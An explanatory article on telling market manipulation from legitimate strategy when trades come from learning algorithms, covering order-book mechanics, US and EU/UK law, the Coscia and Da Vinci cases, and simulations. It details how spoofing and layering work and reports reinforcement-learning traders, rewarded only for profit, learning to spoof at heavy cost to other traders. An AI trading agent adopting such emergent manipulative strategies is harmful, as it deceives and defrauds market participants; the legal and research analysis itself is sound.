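# Telling market manipulation from legitimate strategy when the trader is a learning algorithm

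## What is market manipulation, and what is a learning trader?

Market manipulation is interference with a market that gives other people a false price for an asset, or a false picture of how many people want to buy or sell it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, defines it by intent, as "intentional or willful conduct designed to deceive or defraud investors" (cited in Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021, *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), its counterpart for futures, also has a term for the result. Its *Futures Glossary* defines an artificial price as one that manipulation has made higher or lower than supply and demand would have. This definition is of limited use for identifying manipulation because it relies on already knowing what manipulation is.

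A learning trader is a trading program whose strategy results from training on a reward, usually profit. It can settle on a pattern of orders that would look like manipulation if a person had chosen it, even though nobody programmed or requested that pattern. This is called emergent manipulation. When the trader was a person, or a program that a person had written line by line, it made sense to ask what the trader meant to do, even if the answer was hard to get. It is less clear that the question makes sense for a learning trader. Understanding why this is a problem for the law requires some knowledge of how an exchange works and how such a program learns.

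### The order book and its cancelled orders

Most exchanges run on an order book, a list of the unfilled buy and sell orders for an asset, arranged by price. These are limit orders, meaning orders to buy or sell at a stated price or better. In a sample book from Wang and colleagues, the lowest-priced sell orders are for 8 shares at $101.03 and 20 at $101.04. The highest-priced buy orders are for 3 shares at $101.01, 200 at $101.00, 11 at $100.99 and 18 at $100.98. If a new trader offers to buy 10 shares for up to $101.04, the order fills immediately, with 8 shares at $101.03 and 2 at $101.04. Each trade happens at the price of the order already in the book. An unmatched order stays in the book until somebody trades with it or its owner cancels it.

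Cancellation is by far the commoner end. Khomyn and Putniņš (2021), in *Algos gone wild*, put the share of US stock orders that traders cancel before any trade at 97%. It also happens fast. For large US stocks in the last quarter of 2025, the SEC's *Conditional Frequency* chart puts 57% of cancellations within a tenth of a second of the order and 76% within one second. (Large here means the 100 biggest companies by market value, and the count includes partial cancellations, as the SEC's *Quote Life Report Methodology* (2021) explains.)

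Most of these figures can be explained by ordinary market making rather than widespread deceit. A market maker is a trader who keeps both buy and sell orders in the book and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose a market maker offers to buy at $101.01 and to sell at $101.03, and news arrives that makes the share worth $101.10. Whoever reacts first can buy from the market maker at $101.03 and gain seven cents a share. Traders call this being "picked off", and market makers try to avoid it by cancelling the old order before anyone reaches it. Citadel Securities' *Why Restricting Cancel Rates Can Increase Bid Ask Spreads* (2021) compares a limit order to an option that its owner gives to everyone else in the market. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with an interest in keeping cancellation cheap, but the comparison is fair.

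Khomyn and Putniņš turn the same reasoning into a small model. Their market maker watches several signals, such as the prices of related shares, and revises both its buy order and its sell order whenever a signal brings relevant news. It also revises both after each trade, since a trade is news too. Write U for the rate at which relevant news arrives and λ for the rate of trades. The number of messages sent to the exchange for each trade is then

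(2U + 2λ) / λ = 2 + 2U/λ.

If relevant news arrives fifty times for every trade, an honest market maker sends 102 messages per trade. Quoting on several exchanges raises the figure further, because the market maker revises its quotes on all of them after each piece of news, while the trades are divided among them. The average US stock traded on about two exchanges in 1998 and ten in 2018. When Khomyn and Putniņš compared the model with 2018 data, most stocks on most days fell within the range it allows for market making. The remaining 17% of observations were above that range, which is a reason to examine them more closely but does not prove manipulation.

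Ordinary investors also cancel orders when the price has moved so far away that the orders have little chance of trading. *Fast and slow cancellations and trader behavior* considers this risk of not trading alongside the risk of being picked off. The model of ordinary trading in *Queuing Uncertainty of Limit Orders* even produces bursts of new orders followed by immediate cancellations, a pattern that looks suspicious on a chart.

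### Four forms of manipulation

Spoofing means placing orders to mislead others about supply or demand, usually intending to cancel them once an order on the opposite side has traded. It works because many traders look for clues in the order book. When they see many buy orders, some expect the price to rise and buy, which raises the price. Wang and colleagues show an alleged case from the files of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that lasted 0.6 seconds. The trader placed large sell orders, which drove the price down until the trader's own buy order went through. The trader immediately replaced the sell orders with large buy orders, which pushed the price up again, and sold at the higher price.

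Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices on one side of the book. These orders look more like the work of many buyers than a single large order does.

In open-market manipulation, a trader moves the price through real purchases or sales and profits from the movement, with no need for false statements or cancelled orders. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a market where this is possible because doubling an order's size less than doubles its effect on the price. In the paper's model, a trade of v units shifts the price by θ|v|^δ, where θ is a small constant and δ is less than one. The paper sets δ to 0.1, so buying ten units one at a time raises the price by 10θ in total, while selling all ten at once lowers it by only about 1.3θ. Trading costs reduce the gain but do not necessarily eliminate it.

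Benchmark manipulation means trading to move a reference price that affects the value of the trader's other contracts. For example, a trader might hold a contract that pays out on the closing price of a million shares. Buying heavily in the last minutes of the day might lose the trader $20,000 on the shares but raise the closing price by five cents, which adds $50,000 to the contract's payout.

### One record, two reasons

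Suppose that one account placed two of the orders in the sample book, the sell order for 20 shares at $101.04 and the buy order for 200 shares at $101.00. The exchange's record of the account covers less than half a second. Suppose also that the price of stock-index futures, which often moves just before the prices of individual shares, drops a moment before the last message in the record.

| Time | On the record | If the account belongs to a spoofer | If it belongs to a market maker |
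|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Order to sell 20 at $101.04 | Wants to be rid of 20 shares | Offers the few shares it holds |
| 50 ms | Order to buy 200 at $101.00 | Wants others to see demand, and does not want the shares | Wants to restock |
| 400 ms | The 20 shares sell at $101.04 | Buyers have taken the bait | Buyers have come |
| 450 ms | Buy order cancelled | The order has done its job | Futures have fallen, so $101.00 is now too much to pay |

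The spoofer received $2,020.80 for the 20 shares, a dollar more than the $2,019.80 they would have received by selling straight away to the other buyers in the book. The gain is small, but it adds up if a program repeats the trade thousands of times a day.

The market maker sent the same messages as the spoofer, in the same sequence, and made the same sale. Its 200-share order was honest, but anyone who read it as a sign of rising demand and paid $101.04 for that reason is in the same position as the spoofer's victim. Both orders also look ordinary. The SEC's figures show that a lifetime of 400 milliseconds is normal, and so is a price one cent behind the best. The SEC's *Equity Market Speed Relative to Order Placement* found that, in data from late 2013, about 62% of cancellations were of orders that began away from the best price.

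If the futures had not moved, the market maker would have left its buy order in the book, whereas the spoofer would have cancelled anyway. No single record of messages shows this difference. When the CFTC wrote its guidance on spoofing, some commenters on the draft feared that lawful trading might be "indistinguishable" from what the new rule banned. The CFTC (2013) answered that cancelling in good faith, as part of a real attempt to trade, is not spoofing, and that it would look at the market context and the person's pattern of trading. Wang and Wellman (2017), in an earlier paper also called *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, think spoofing is hard to stamp out because the intent behind an order is so hard to establish. US courts have remarked that intent may be all that separates lawful trading from unlawful.

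### A trader that learns

The account could instead be run by a program that nobody taught to spoof or to make markets. Such a program usually learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries things out and shifts towards whatever has brought it the most reward. The state is the input the program receives at a given moment, which here means the orders in the book, recent prices, and its own cash and shares. The action is what it does next, such as posting an order, cancelling one or waiting. The reward is a number that follows each action, for a trader typically the change in the value of its cash and shares. The policy is the program's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for a policy that makes the total reward, on average, as large as possible.

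The designer chooses the available actions and the reward, and training determines the policy. In the market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, for example, the program chooses at each of 21 steps how much to trade, from selling 15 units to buying 15. It must finish with a net holding of zero, so any profit has to come from the trading itself.

One of the older methods, Q-learning, shows how a strategy can form without an author. (Tsaknaki and colleagues use a more elaborate method based on neural networks, and trace the use of Q-learning in trading back to 2006.) The program keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, its running estimate of all the reward that will follow. After each step it corrects the score:

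new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η × [r + best Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the program's new state, "best" means the highest score of any action a′ available in s′, and η is a small number that sets how fast the program learns.

Posting a buy order for 200 shares earns nothing immediately. But if a sale at a good price tends to follow soon afterwards, the formula passes part of that gain back to the step before it and, over many runs, to earlier steps, until posting the large order has a high score. Cancelling the order after the sale also comes to score well, because an order left in the book may trade at a loss. If other traders often sell into the large order before the program can cancel it, the formula passes those losses back in the same way, and the program doesn't learn to post and cancel large orders.

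This calculation doesn't include other people's beliefs. The large order is profitable only if somebody misreads it, but the program observes only the resulting rise in price. The calculation also leaves out the law, unless a designer has built it into the reward or removed certain actions from those available. Experiments are needed to show how readily real training runs produce such a policy, but *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a learning trader told only to make a profit discovered spoofing.

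The half-second record might also have come from a third kind of trader, a learning algorithm. In that case, neither the spoofer's explanation for cancelling the buy order nor the market maker's would fit. An engineer asked why the account cancelled could truthfully reply that "cancel" had the highest score in that state.

### Conduct, intention and responsibility

Arguments about such cases tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the conduct was manipulative, whether anyone intended it, and who is responsible for it. A common defence is that nobody meant to manipulate the market, so there was no manipulation, so nobody is to blame. Both inferences need their own argument.

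Some definitions of market manipulation refer only to orders and prices. Tsaknaki and colleagues use one from the economists Huberman and Stanzl, under which a trading plan manipulates the price if it begins and ends with no holdings and makes money on average purely through its own effect on the price. A program can meet this definition just as a person can, but it is doubtful that a program could meet the SEC's definition, which includes intention. Much disagreement over whether an algorithm "really" manipulated a market arises because people are using different kinds of definition.

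Lawmakers can require different states of mind for different kinds of conduct. The CFTC's 2013 guidance covers three bans in one subsection of US futures law. A trader who buys above the lowest price on offer, or sells below the highest bid, breaks the first rule regardless of intent, although the CFTC said it did not mean to pursue a single trade made purely by accident. A trader who disrupts the orderly close of trading breaks the second only if they were at least reckless. Recklessness is not enough for spoofing, because the statute requires an intent to cancel the order before it trades, and this makes the spoofing ban the hardest of the three to apply to a learning trader.

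Who is legally responsible is a separate question, since the law often holds one party liable for what another did. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong that it neither wanted nor knew about. With a learning trader, those responsible could include the firm that runs the program and takes the profit, the developers who chose the reward, and the staff who were supposed to monitor it. Any of them might have been careless without intending any of the program's orders.

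## What must be proved before trading counts as manipulation?

What must be proved depends on the country and the kind of case. To convict someone of spoofing in the United States, a prosecutor must prove what that person meant to do with an order when placing it. A British or European regulator bringing a civil case can usually win by proving that the order was likely to mislead other traders. When a person chose the orders, the two tests tend to give the same result, because someone who repeatedly places misleading orders generally means to mislead. The results can differ when the trader is a learning algorithm, because it may place misleading orders that no person intended.

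A hypothetical developer builds a program that can post an order, cancel one or wait, and rewards it only for profit. After training, the program trades like the spoofer in the half-second record. It posts a small sell order, then a buy order ten times as large just below the best price. It cancels the large order as soon as the small one sells, half a second passes, or anyone starts to fill the large one. Half of its small orders trade, compared with one in a thousand of its large ones, and other traders raise their bids when the large orders appear. The developer never had spoofing in mind, and nobody at the firm has looked closely at the orders.

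### The American ban on spoofing

Congress banned spoofing in the futures markets in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. The ban is now a paragraph of the Commodity Exchange Act, and the U.S. Code's amendment notes list no later change to it. The ban applies to "any person" whose conduct is spoofing or is "of the character of" spoofing, which it defines in parentheses as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...".

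A prosecutor does not have to show that the price moved or that anyone lost money. According to the CFTC, a single order can break the law if the trader placed it with the forbidden intent. The offence is complete once the order is in the book, so the case depends almost entirely on what the trader intended. Under the CFTC's guidance, recklessness is not enough. Commenters on the draft wanted exemptions for any order that other traders had a real chance of filling and for orders that had partly filled. The final guidance does not include the first exemption, and the CFTC refused to treat a partial fill as an automatic defence.

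The hypothetical trading program placed thousands of orders that it was almost certain to cancel. But the spoofing ban covers persons, and a program is not a person in law, so a prosecutor would need a human who intended the cancellations. The developer did not know about them. A prosecutor might argue that the ban's phrase "of the character of" covers conduct that looks just like spoofing even without the intent, but that argument is unlikely to succeed after the first criminal case under the ban.

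### How a court found intent in a program

The defendant in that case was Michael Coscia, the owner of Panther Energy Trading. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the verdict in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017) noted that no federal appeals court had previously given guidance on the scope of the ban.

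Coscia traded through two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, which he had commissioned from a programmer, Jeremiah Park. One round in copper futures shows how they worked. The program offered to sell five contracts at 32755, above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the apparent demand attracted a buyer at 32755. Next it did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at 32750 and placing sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. The price fell, and the program bought its five contracts at 32750 and cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011, the programs repeated it tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

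Nobody disputed that Coscia had cancelled nearly all of his large orders. The jury had to decide whether he intended to cancel them when he placed them, and the evidence on that point came from three sources.

Park gave the most direct testimony. He said Coscia had asked him for a program that would act "[l]ike a decoy", with large orders that would "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react.

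The program also treated large and small orders differently. It cancelled the large orders if a set time passed, usually measured in milliseconds, if the small order on the other side filled completely, or if one of the large orders began to fill. If a small order partly filled, the program left the rest in the book. When asked about this difference in a CFTC deposition, Coscia said, "That's just how it was programmed."

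Coscia's trading records fitted the rules. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% for other high-frequency traders. His average order was about sixteen times the size of his average trade, while for other traders the ratio was roughly one to two and a half. A compliance director at another exchange, where Coscia used the same programs, testified that traders normally place orders of about one size and cancel them at one rate, and that Coscia was the only trader his team had found with two of each.

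Coscia's lawyers replied that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and that nothing tangible separated his intent from theirs. The judges held that the difference was in what the trader intended when placing the order. They said a lawful trader may cancel if something happens later, but a spoofer places orders that he never intends to fill.

This argument is incomplete as stated, because Coscia's program also cancelled only if something happened, such as time passing or an order filling. The government's opponents argued that the case rested entirely on a distinction between intending to fill under some conditions and intending to cancel under some conditions. The court answered in a footnote that Coscia had a "present intent to always cancel". That answer is convincing because of how his three conditions worked together. The program cancelled a large order when the time ran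 out, when the small order filled, or when somebody began to trade with the large order, so every path ended in cancellation. There was no path on which the large order traded in full and the program did what Coscia wanted. The market maker in the half-second record has such a path, because if the futures price holds steady and a seller comes along, it buys the 200 shares, which is an acceptable outcome for its strategy.

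This way of reading a program also works quite well for the hypothetical trader. Its three conditions match Coscia's, and an investigator who had the policy could check that they never allow a willing trade. But the judges then inferred Coscia's state of mind from the rules he had ordered, and that step doesn't carry over because nobody ordered the hypothetical trader's rules.

Coscia testified that, after long watching the screen, he noticed more trading when one side of the book was larger than the other, and built a program around that observation. A learning trader finds the same pattern by trial and error. Coscia's explanation failed because Park, his programmer, could testify that Coscia had asked for a decoy. No one could give that testimony about a learning program whose developer had asked only for profit.

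The decision leaves open whether the records and the rules would have been enough without Park's testimony. The judges wrote that the cancellation rules, read together, clearly showed an intent to cancel. But they also wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing, and on appeal they had to decide only whether a rational jury could have convicted on the evidence as a whole.

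The court also considered the statute's words "of the character of". Coscia had argued that the parenthesis after "spoofing" gave only an example, so the definition had to come from the trade, and the trade had none. The court read the parenthesis as the definition. That reading makes it hard to prosecute conduct that resembles spoofing but lacks the required intent. The reading is not quite conclusive, because the court added that Coscia's conduct would have been covered under either reading.

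### Shares, scienter and trades that really happen

The ban on spoofing covers futures and some related contracts. For shares, US authorities rely on older and broader provisions. *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a guide from the law firm King & Spalding, lists several of them and a rule on disruptive quoting from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. The best known of the broader provisions is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbids deception in connection with buying or selling securities.

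Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, but here recklessness can count. The CFTC's guidance quotes two appeals courts on the meaning of recklessness. In 1977, the Seventh Circuit described it as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading buyers or sellers, when the defendant either knew of that danger or could not have missed it. In 2010, the Ninth Circuit put more weight on the defendant's "actual state of mind".

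Under either version, a developer who released a profit-seeking program without checking its orders might be liable, depending on how obvious the danger was. Ten years ago, few people could have foreseen that such a program would spoof, but each published experiment in which one does makes it harder for a developer to claim ignorance.

King & Spalding's guide, however, states that all the American provisions, including Rule 10b-5, require proof of an intent to cancel. If that is right, recklessness helps a prosecutor less than it seems to. The likely reason for the requirement is that an order contains no false statement. On the usual theory, an order is deceptive when its owner does not want it to trade. Without that intention, it is unclear what the deception consists of.

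Federal courts have disagreed for decades over whether a trader can manipulate a market through real transactions alone. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit upheld penalties against brokers who had propped up a share price by bidding high and buying whatever others wanted to sell. The court held that a manipulative purpose could make even genuine purchases unlawful. In the same year, the Third Circuit took a narrower view in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt*, which concerned a lender that had sold shares short. It held that short sales are not manipulation unless the seller does something more to put false information into the market.

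The disagreement between *Markowski* and *Colkitt* hardly helps the authorities when a learning trader settles on open-market manipulation, for instance by buying in small steps and selling in one block, as in the model of Tsaknaki and colleagues. The case is weak under either approach, because *Markowski* requires a manipulative purpose, which nobody had, and *Colkitt* requires something false, when every trade was real.

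The same dispute arises over orders that could have traded but did not. Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anyone fast enough could have accepted them, and some people did. He cited two trial-court decisions. In *United States v. Radley* (2009), the judge rejected a charge of manipulating the price of propane because the defendants were willing and able to honour all their bids. In *CP Stone Fort Holdings v. Doe(s)* (2016), the judge saw no false appearance of supply and demand in orders that a willing trader could have matched at any time. The Seventh Circuit distinguished both cases because neither involved a program developed to create an illusion while avoiding trades. Nobody developed the hypothetical trader for that purpose either, so its firm's lawyers would have a better basis for citing *Radley* than Coscia had. However, the program withdraws as soon as anyone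 accepts, which would count against them.

### Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation

European law starts instead with an order's effect on the market. Under Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), an order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. It also qualifies if it holds, or is likely to hold, the price at an abnormal or artificial level. A further clause covers deception and "fictitious" devices that affect the price. The regulation replaced an earlier EU directive in 2016, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

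Article 12 also names algorithmic and high-frequency trading. An algorithm's orders, changes and cancellations count as manipulation if they have one of the effects just described and cause it by disrupting the exchange's system, making it harder for others to pick out the genuine orders, or creating a misleading signal, in particular by starting or strengthening a trend.

The main definition does not mention the trader's state of mind, and the drafting suggests that this was deliberate. Article 12 covers spreading rumours and submitting false benchmark figures only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false. Its clause on orders has no such condition. *The Legal and Economic Implications from Recent UK Spoofing Cases*, a Cornerstone Research article by economic consultants and a former CFTC enforcement director, calls the British civil regime "effects-based".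 The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) need only prove that the orders created a false or misleading impression, whatever the trader intended.

The regulator does not have to show that the price moved much. The FCA fined Coscia £597,993 because his programs created a false impression of how many contracts were on offer at a London exchange, although it accepted that they had no significant impact on prices there.

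A trader can escape the main definition in Article 12 by showing that it had legitimate reasons for the order and that the order conformed to an accepted market practice, meaning one that a regulator has formally approved. Intent seems to matter again here, because the defence depends on the trader's reasons, but the trader now bears the burden of proof. A learning trader's opacity therefore makes it harder for the firm to defend itself under Article 12, whereas in an American case it makes the prosecutor's job harder, because the prosecutor has to prove what someone meant. If the firm's program withdraws a buy order whenever somebody starts to accept it, the firm would have to name a legitimate reason for that order. Saying that "the action had the highest score" explains what caused the order but doesn't give a reason for it. An honest market maker seldom needs this defence because its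 orders are true signals, in that it will trade on them if nothing changes.

Intent may also become relevant again because the signal must be "false" or misleading. An order to buy 200 shares is a genuine offer while it lasts, so one can ask what is false about it. The usual British description of layering, which a tribunal adopted in an earlier case, refers to large orders placed "without a genuine intention that the orders will be executed". If the missing intention is what makes an order false, it is hard to say how the test applies to an order with no intention of any kind behind it. One answer is that the hypothetical trader's policy makes the signal misleading regardless of intent, because other traders treat an order as an offer they can accept and the policy withdraws it before they can. This argument works well for a program that lets one large order in a thousand trade, but if half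 of them traded, the regulator would find it much harder to say what was false.

In 2026 the EU revised the list of warning signs that regulators and firms use when they apply Article 12. The article kept its core wording, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) repeats in its explanatory notes. The *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) now let regulators and firms measure a suspicious pattern over periods longer or shorter than a trading day, which the Commission thought especially relevant to algorithms. They may also consider orders that cause a large change in volume without a large change in price, and traders who hold no big position but stand to gain from a price movement in some other way. The revised entry on layering and spoofing refers to "orders with no intention to be executed". A firm could cite that phrase in its defence, but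 the list only illustrates the offence and does not add to what a regulator must prove. The changes took effect on 5 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026). They do not bind the UK, where the Treasury has its own power to adjust the warning signs.

Intent matters in criminal law in both the EU and the UK. A 2014 EU directive requires member states to criminalise market manipulation at least when it is serious and intentional. In the UK, section 90 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to create a false or misleading impression of a market, but only if the person intended to create that impression. Cornerstone Research found that, as of 2020, British authorities had never criminally prosecuted spoofing and had instead used the civil route, where they did not need to prove intent.

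### The Da Vinci case

The leading British example is the High Court's decision in *Financial Conduct Authority v Da Vinci Invest Ltd* (2015). Mr Justice Snowden decided it under the law that Article 12 later replaced, but the test was nearly the same. That law covered orders that gave, or were likely to give, a false or misleading impression of supply, demand or price, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and kept to accepted market practice.

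The traders were three Hungarians working from Budapest. Swift Trade, a Canadian firm, had suspended their accounts in 2007 after complaints about suspected layering. In August 2010 they began trading with money from Da Vinci Invest, an English fund manager that was to take half the net profit. They traded contracts for difference, which pay out the change in a share's price. Whenever they ordered one from their broker, Goldman Sachs, its system automatically placed a matching order for the shares themselves, which reached the order book under Goldman Sachs' name.

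Unlike Coscia, these traders mixed large and small orders on the same side of the book. The small ones, often of about 100 shares, improved the best price. They placed the large ones close enough behind it to look like strong demand, but far enough away to be unlikely to trade. When the price had risen, the traders sold, cancelled the large orders and began again in the other direction. Cornerstone Research reconstructed their trading in the mining company Aquarius Platinum on 6 December 2010, and the data fit six such cycles in about 39 minutes. The FCA counted 1,862 suspicious incidents in all, which accounted for about 83% of the orders and 97% of the gross profit. In almost every incident, the share price followed the orders up and down.

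On 15 December BATS, a trading platform, told the regulator that someone had repeatedly bought at the bottom of a price swing and sold at the top. Goldman Sachs, whose own surveillance had found 12 suspicious occasions since September, reported Da Vinci Invest on 21 December and cut off its access to the market the next day. Da Vinci Invest's managing director protested, and by 27 December the company was negotiating with another broker. The traders were back in the market in February 2011, partly for a sister company in Singapore and partly for their own company, Mineworld. They had tried to keep Mineworld's account secret from the managing director, but he found out shortly before trading began, when the new broker mistakenly copied him into some emails. BATS raised the alarm again in March and April, and the regulator obtained injunctions in July.

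According to the FCA, the court imposed penalties totalling £7,570,000 on the three traders, Mineworld and Da Vinci Invest for abuse involving 186 shares. The traders did not attend the trial, so the judge did not hear from them what they had intended. Nor was there a witness like Jeremiah Park, the programmer who testified in the Coscia case. The FCA could still win because it mostly had to prove a pattern of orders and its likely effect on other traders. The penalty on Da Vinci Invest also shows that a company can be liable for trading that others carried out in its name.

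The Hungarian traders in *Da Vinci* chose their orders by hand, and Coscia had his program written to specification, so neither case shows directly how a court would treat a pattern that nobody chose. But the reasoning in *Da Vinci* is easier to extend to a learning trader because it depends less on a person's plan.

### The hypothetical trader under each test

The table below applies the tests to the same program in two situations. The middle column covers a firm that has not looked at the orders, and the right-hand column covers one that has seen a credible alert about the pattern and left the program running. For the futures rules, we assume the program trades futures in the same way.

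| Test | What the authorities must prove | Nobody has noticed | Alert seen, program still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing (futures) | A person's intent, when placing an order, to cancel it before it trades | Probably not met | Arguable, if someone in charge understood the pattern |
| US ban on disrupting the close (futures) | At least reckless disregard for orderly trading in the closing period | Not met, unless releasing the program was itself reckless | Probably met, for disruptive orders in that period |
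| SEC Rule 10b-5 (shares) | Deception, with intent or recklessness | Probably not met | Stronger, though the need to show an intent to cancel may remain |
| Article 12, civil cases (EU and UK) | Orders likely to give a false or misleading signal; the firm may then try to justify them | Probably met | Met as before, and harder to excuse |
| Criminal law in the EU | Intentional manipulation, at least in serious cases | Not met | Arguable |
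| Section 90, Financial Services Act 2012 (UK) | A false impression that the person intended to create | Not met | Arguable |

Running the same program, with the same orders and victims, probably breaks the civil law on manipulation in London or Paris from its first day, but probably does not break the spoofing ban in Chicago. One could fault the American test for leaving victims of an unintended scheme without a spoofing claim, or the European test for allowing a firm to be penalised for something it neither wanted nor knew about. Penalising such a firm is easier to defend when the penalty is civil than it would be if the penalty were prison.

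### After the alert

An alert does not change the orders, so it does not affect whether they were manipulation under Article 12. It affects the size of the penalty and the defences the firm can raise. When Da Vinci Invest was trading, British law let a defendant avoid a penalty by showing that it had taken all reasonable precautions. A firm that responds to its broker's warning by finding another broker will struggle to show that.

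Under the American ban on spoofing, the alert may be decisive, because once someone has read it, there can be a person who intends the orders to be cancelled. Suppose the head of trading reads it, sees that the program places large orders and always withdraws them, and leaves it on because it makes money. When the program places orders the next morning, the head of trading knows they will be withdrawn and has chosen to let that happen. If Coscia could be guilty for commissioning such a program, it would be odd for this person to be innocent after knowingly keeping one.

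The firm can reasonably reply that knowing about a high cancellation rate does not amount to intent, because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders and their managers know it. The prosecutor therefore has to prove the firm knew that the program withdraws its large orders whatever happens, especially when someone begins to accept them. Many alerts don't show this. For example, an automatic message that flags a large order cancelled after a small trade on the other side is consistent with both columns of the half-second record. If a compliance officer investigates such an alert in good faith and wrongly concludes that the program is making markets, the firm has made a mistake, which does not amount to an intent to cancel.

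Even full knowledge may not be enough to prove intent. The Seventh Circuit wrote of a "specific intent" to cancel, a phrase lawyers often use for an aim rather than a result that someone merely foresees. The head of trading could say that the aim was profit and that the cancellations were incidental. That argument is weak here because the profit depends on the cancellations, but no decision about a learning trader has addressed it.

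Recklessness is easier to prove. The CFTC's general rule against deception, modelled on Rule 10b-5, covers reckless conduct, so a regulator could use it where the spoofing ban fails. After a clear alert, the firm knows of the danger that it is misleading other traders, and carrying on without an inquiry looks like the extreme carelessness that the courts describe. The regulator would still have to explain what the deception was.

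Under American rules, liability for spoofing depends on what somebody knew and meant, so a firm may be safer if nobody studies its program's orders too closely. Criminal law limits this protection. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court explained that a defendant who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. That covers a manager who switches off alerts because of what they might reveal, but not one who never installed them and suspected nothing. In the second case, any liability would have to come from separate duties to test and supervise trading algorithms.

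## Do learning traders arrive at manipulation on their own?

In simulated markets, programs trained only to make money have learned spoofing, benchmark manipulation, and schemes that push a price up in order to sell at the top. It is harder to say how far they got there on their own, because whoever builds a simulated market also decides which actions the trader can take, how prices respond to its orders, and how the other traders behave. Those choices can make manipulation the obvious strategy to learn even when the program is rewarded only for profit.

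### Two early experiments

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader in a rising market as a piece on a small grid. Each square is a different holding of two futures contracts, and the investment has grown most at the top right-hand corner. An obstacle between the two top corners represents a contract that is hard to buy because few people are selling it. The piece can move honestly, by buying or selling a contract, or it can spoof, making a "manipulative" version of the same move that shifts the obstacle out of the way. Starting from the top left-hand corner, an honest trader needs four moves to go round the obstacle and reach the top right, while a spoofer needs two.

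When manipulative and legitimate moves cost the same, manipulation was among the best actions in most positions. A large fine eliminated it, but making it unreliable did not, even when it worked only one time in ten.

We can learn something about deterrence from this, but very little about discovery, because the researchers had put the manipulative moves on the list and written the rules so that those moves would succeed. The trader also did no experimenting, because the researchers calculated its best actions directly from the rules of the grid. They noted that manipulation might not be the best choice on a more complex grid, in which case they would have had no manipulation to analyse.

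Takanobu Mizuta's 2020 experiment did not supply such moves. As Tsaknaki and colleagues describe it, a genetic algorithm searched for a profitable way to trade in an artificial market containing trend-followers, who buy after the price has risen. (A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate strategies, discards the poor ones, and makes new ones by combining and slightly altering the rest.) The search found pump and dump, in which a trader buys until others join in and then sells to them at the higher price. Mizuta had supplied traders who were certain to follow a rising price, but the algorithm had to discover how to profit from them.

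### A trader that learned to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) investigated whether a well-meaning developer could produce a spoofing program by accident. *The Agentic Regulator* summarizes this experiment as one in which a profit-seeking trader discovered spoofing.

The simulated market had 1,010 background traders. Five hundred placed random orders around a private estimate of the share's value, and another five hundred bought or sold when the market price differed from their own valuation. The remaining ten were fast traders who predicted the next price movement from the balance of buy and sell orders in the book. Only these ten could be direct victims of spoofing, because the others did not look at waiting orders.

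Byrd began with a hand-coded spoofer. It bought shares, then placed large buy orders just below the best price and kept moving them so that they stayed near the top of the book without trading. Once the fast traders had bid the price up, it sold its shares and cancelled the orders. It earned about $89,000 a day. Byrd used the spoofer's order messages to train a detector, which scores any run of twenty order messages from 0 to 1 by how much it looks like spoofing.

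A Q-learning program then took the spoofer's place. Its picture of the market consisted of up to seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares, whether it had unfilled orders, and whether selling now would reach its profit target. It could do six things:

- buy a fixed number of shares immediately
- place a waiting order to buy at slightly below the current price
- sell all its shares
- cancel its waiting orders
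- cancel them and place a fresh one near the current price
- do nothing

The learning trader's reward was its gain or loss in dollars each time it sold its shares, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange. It trained for ten simulated days, and Byrd then recorded its results for ten more. He ran the whole experiment ten times.

A restricted version that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing earned about $405 a day and lost money on only one day in twenty. The program with all six actions earned far more, though the amount depended on the size of its waiting orders, which Byrd set in advance.

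| Shares in each waiting order | Learning trader's average daily profit | Average daily loss for each of nine fast traders |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | $23,644 | $118,565 |
| 1,000 | $100,450 | $293,520 |
| 1,250 | $119,480 | $499,619 |
| 1,500 | $120,997 | $546,697 |
| 2,000 | $96,195 | $614,292 |
| 2,500 | $61,764 | $756,587 |

Across all six sizes, the unrestricted program averaged a spoofing score of 0.755. A fixed spoofing policy that Byrd wrote using the same six actions scored 0.842, and an honest one scored zero.

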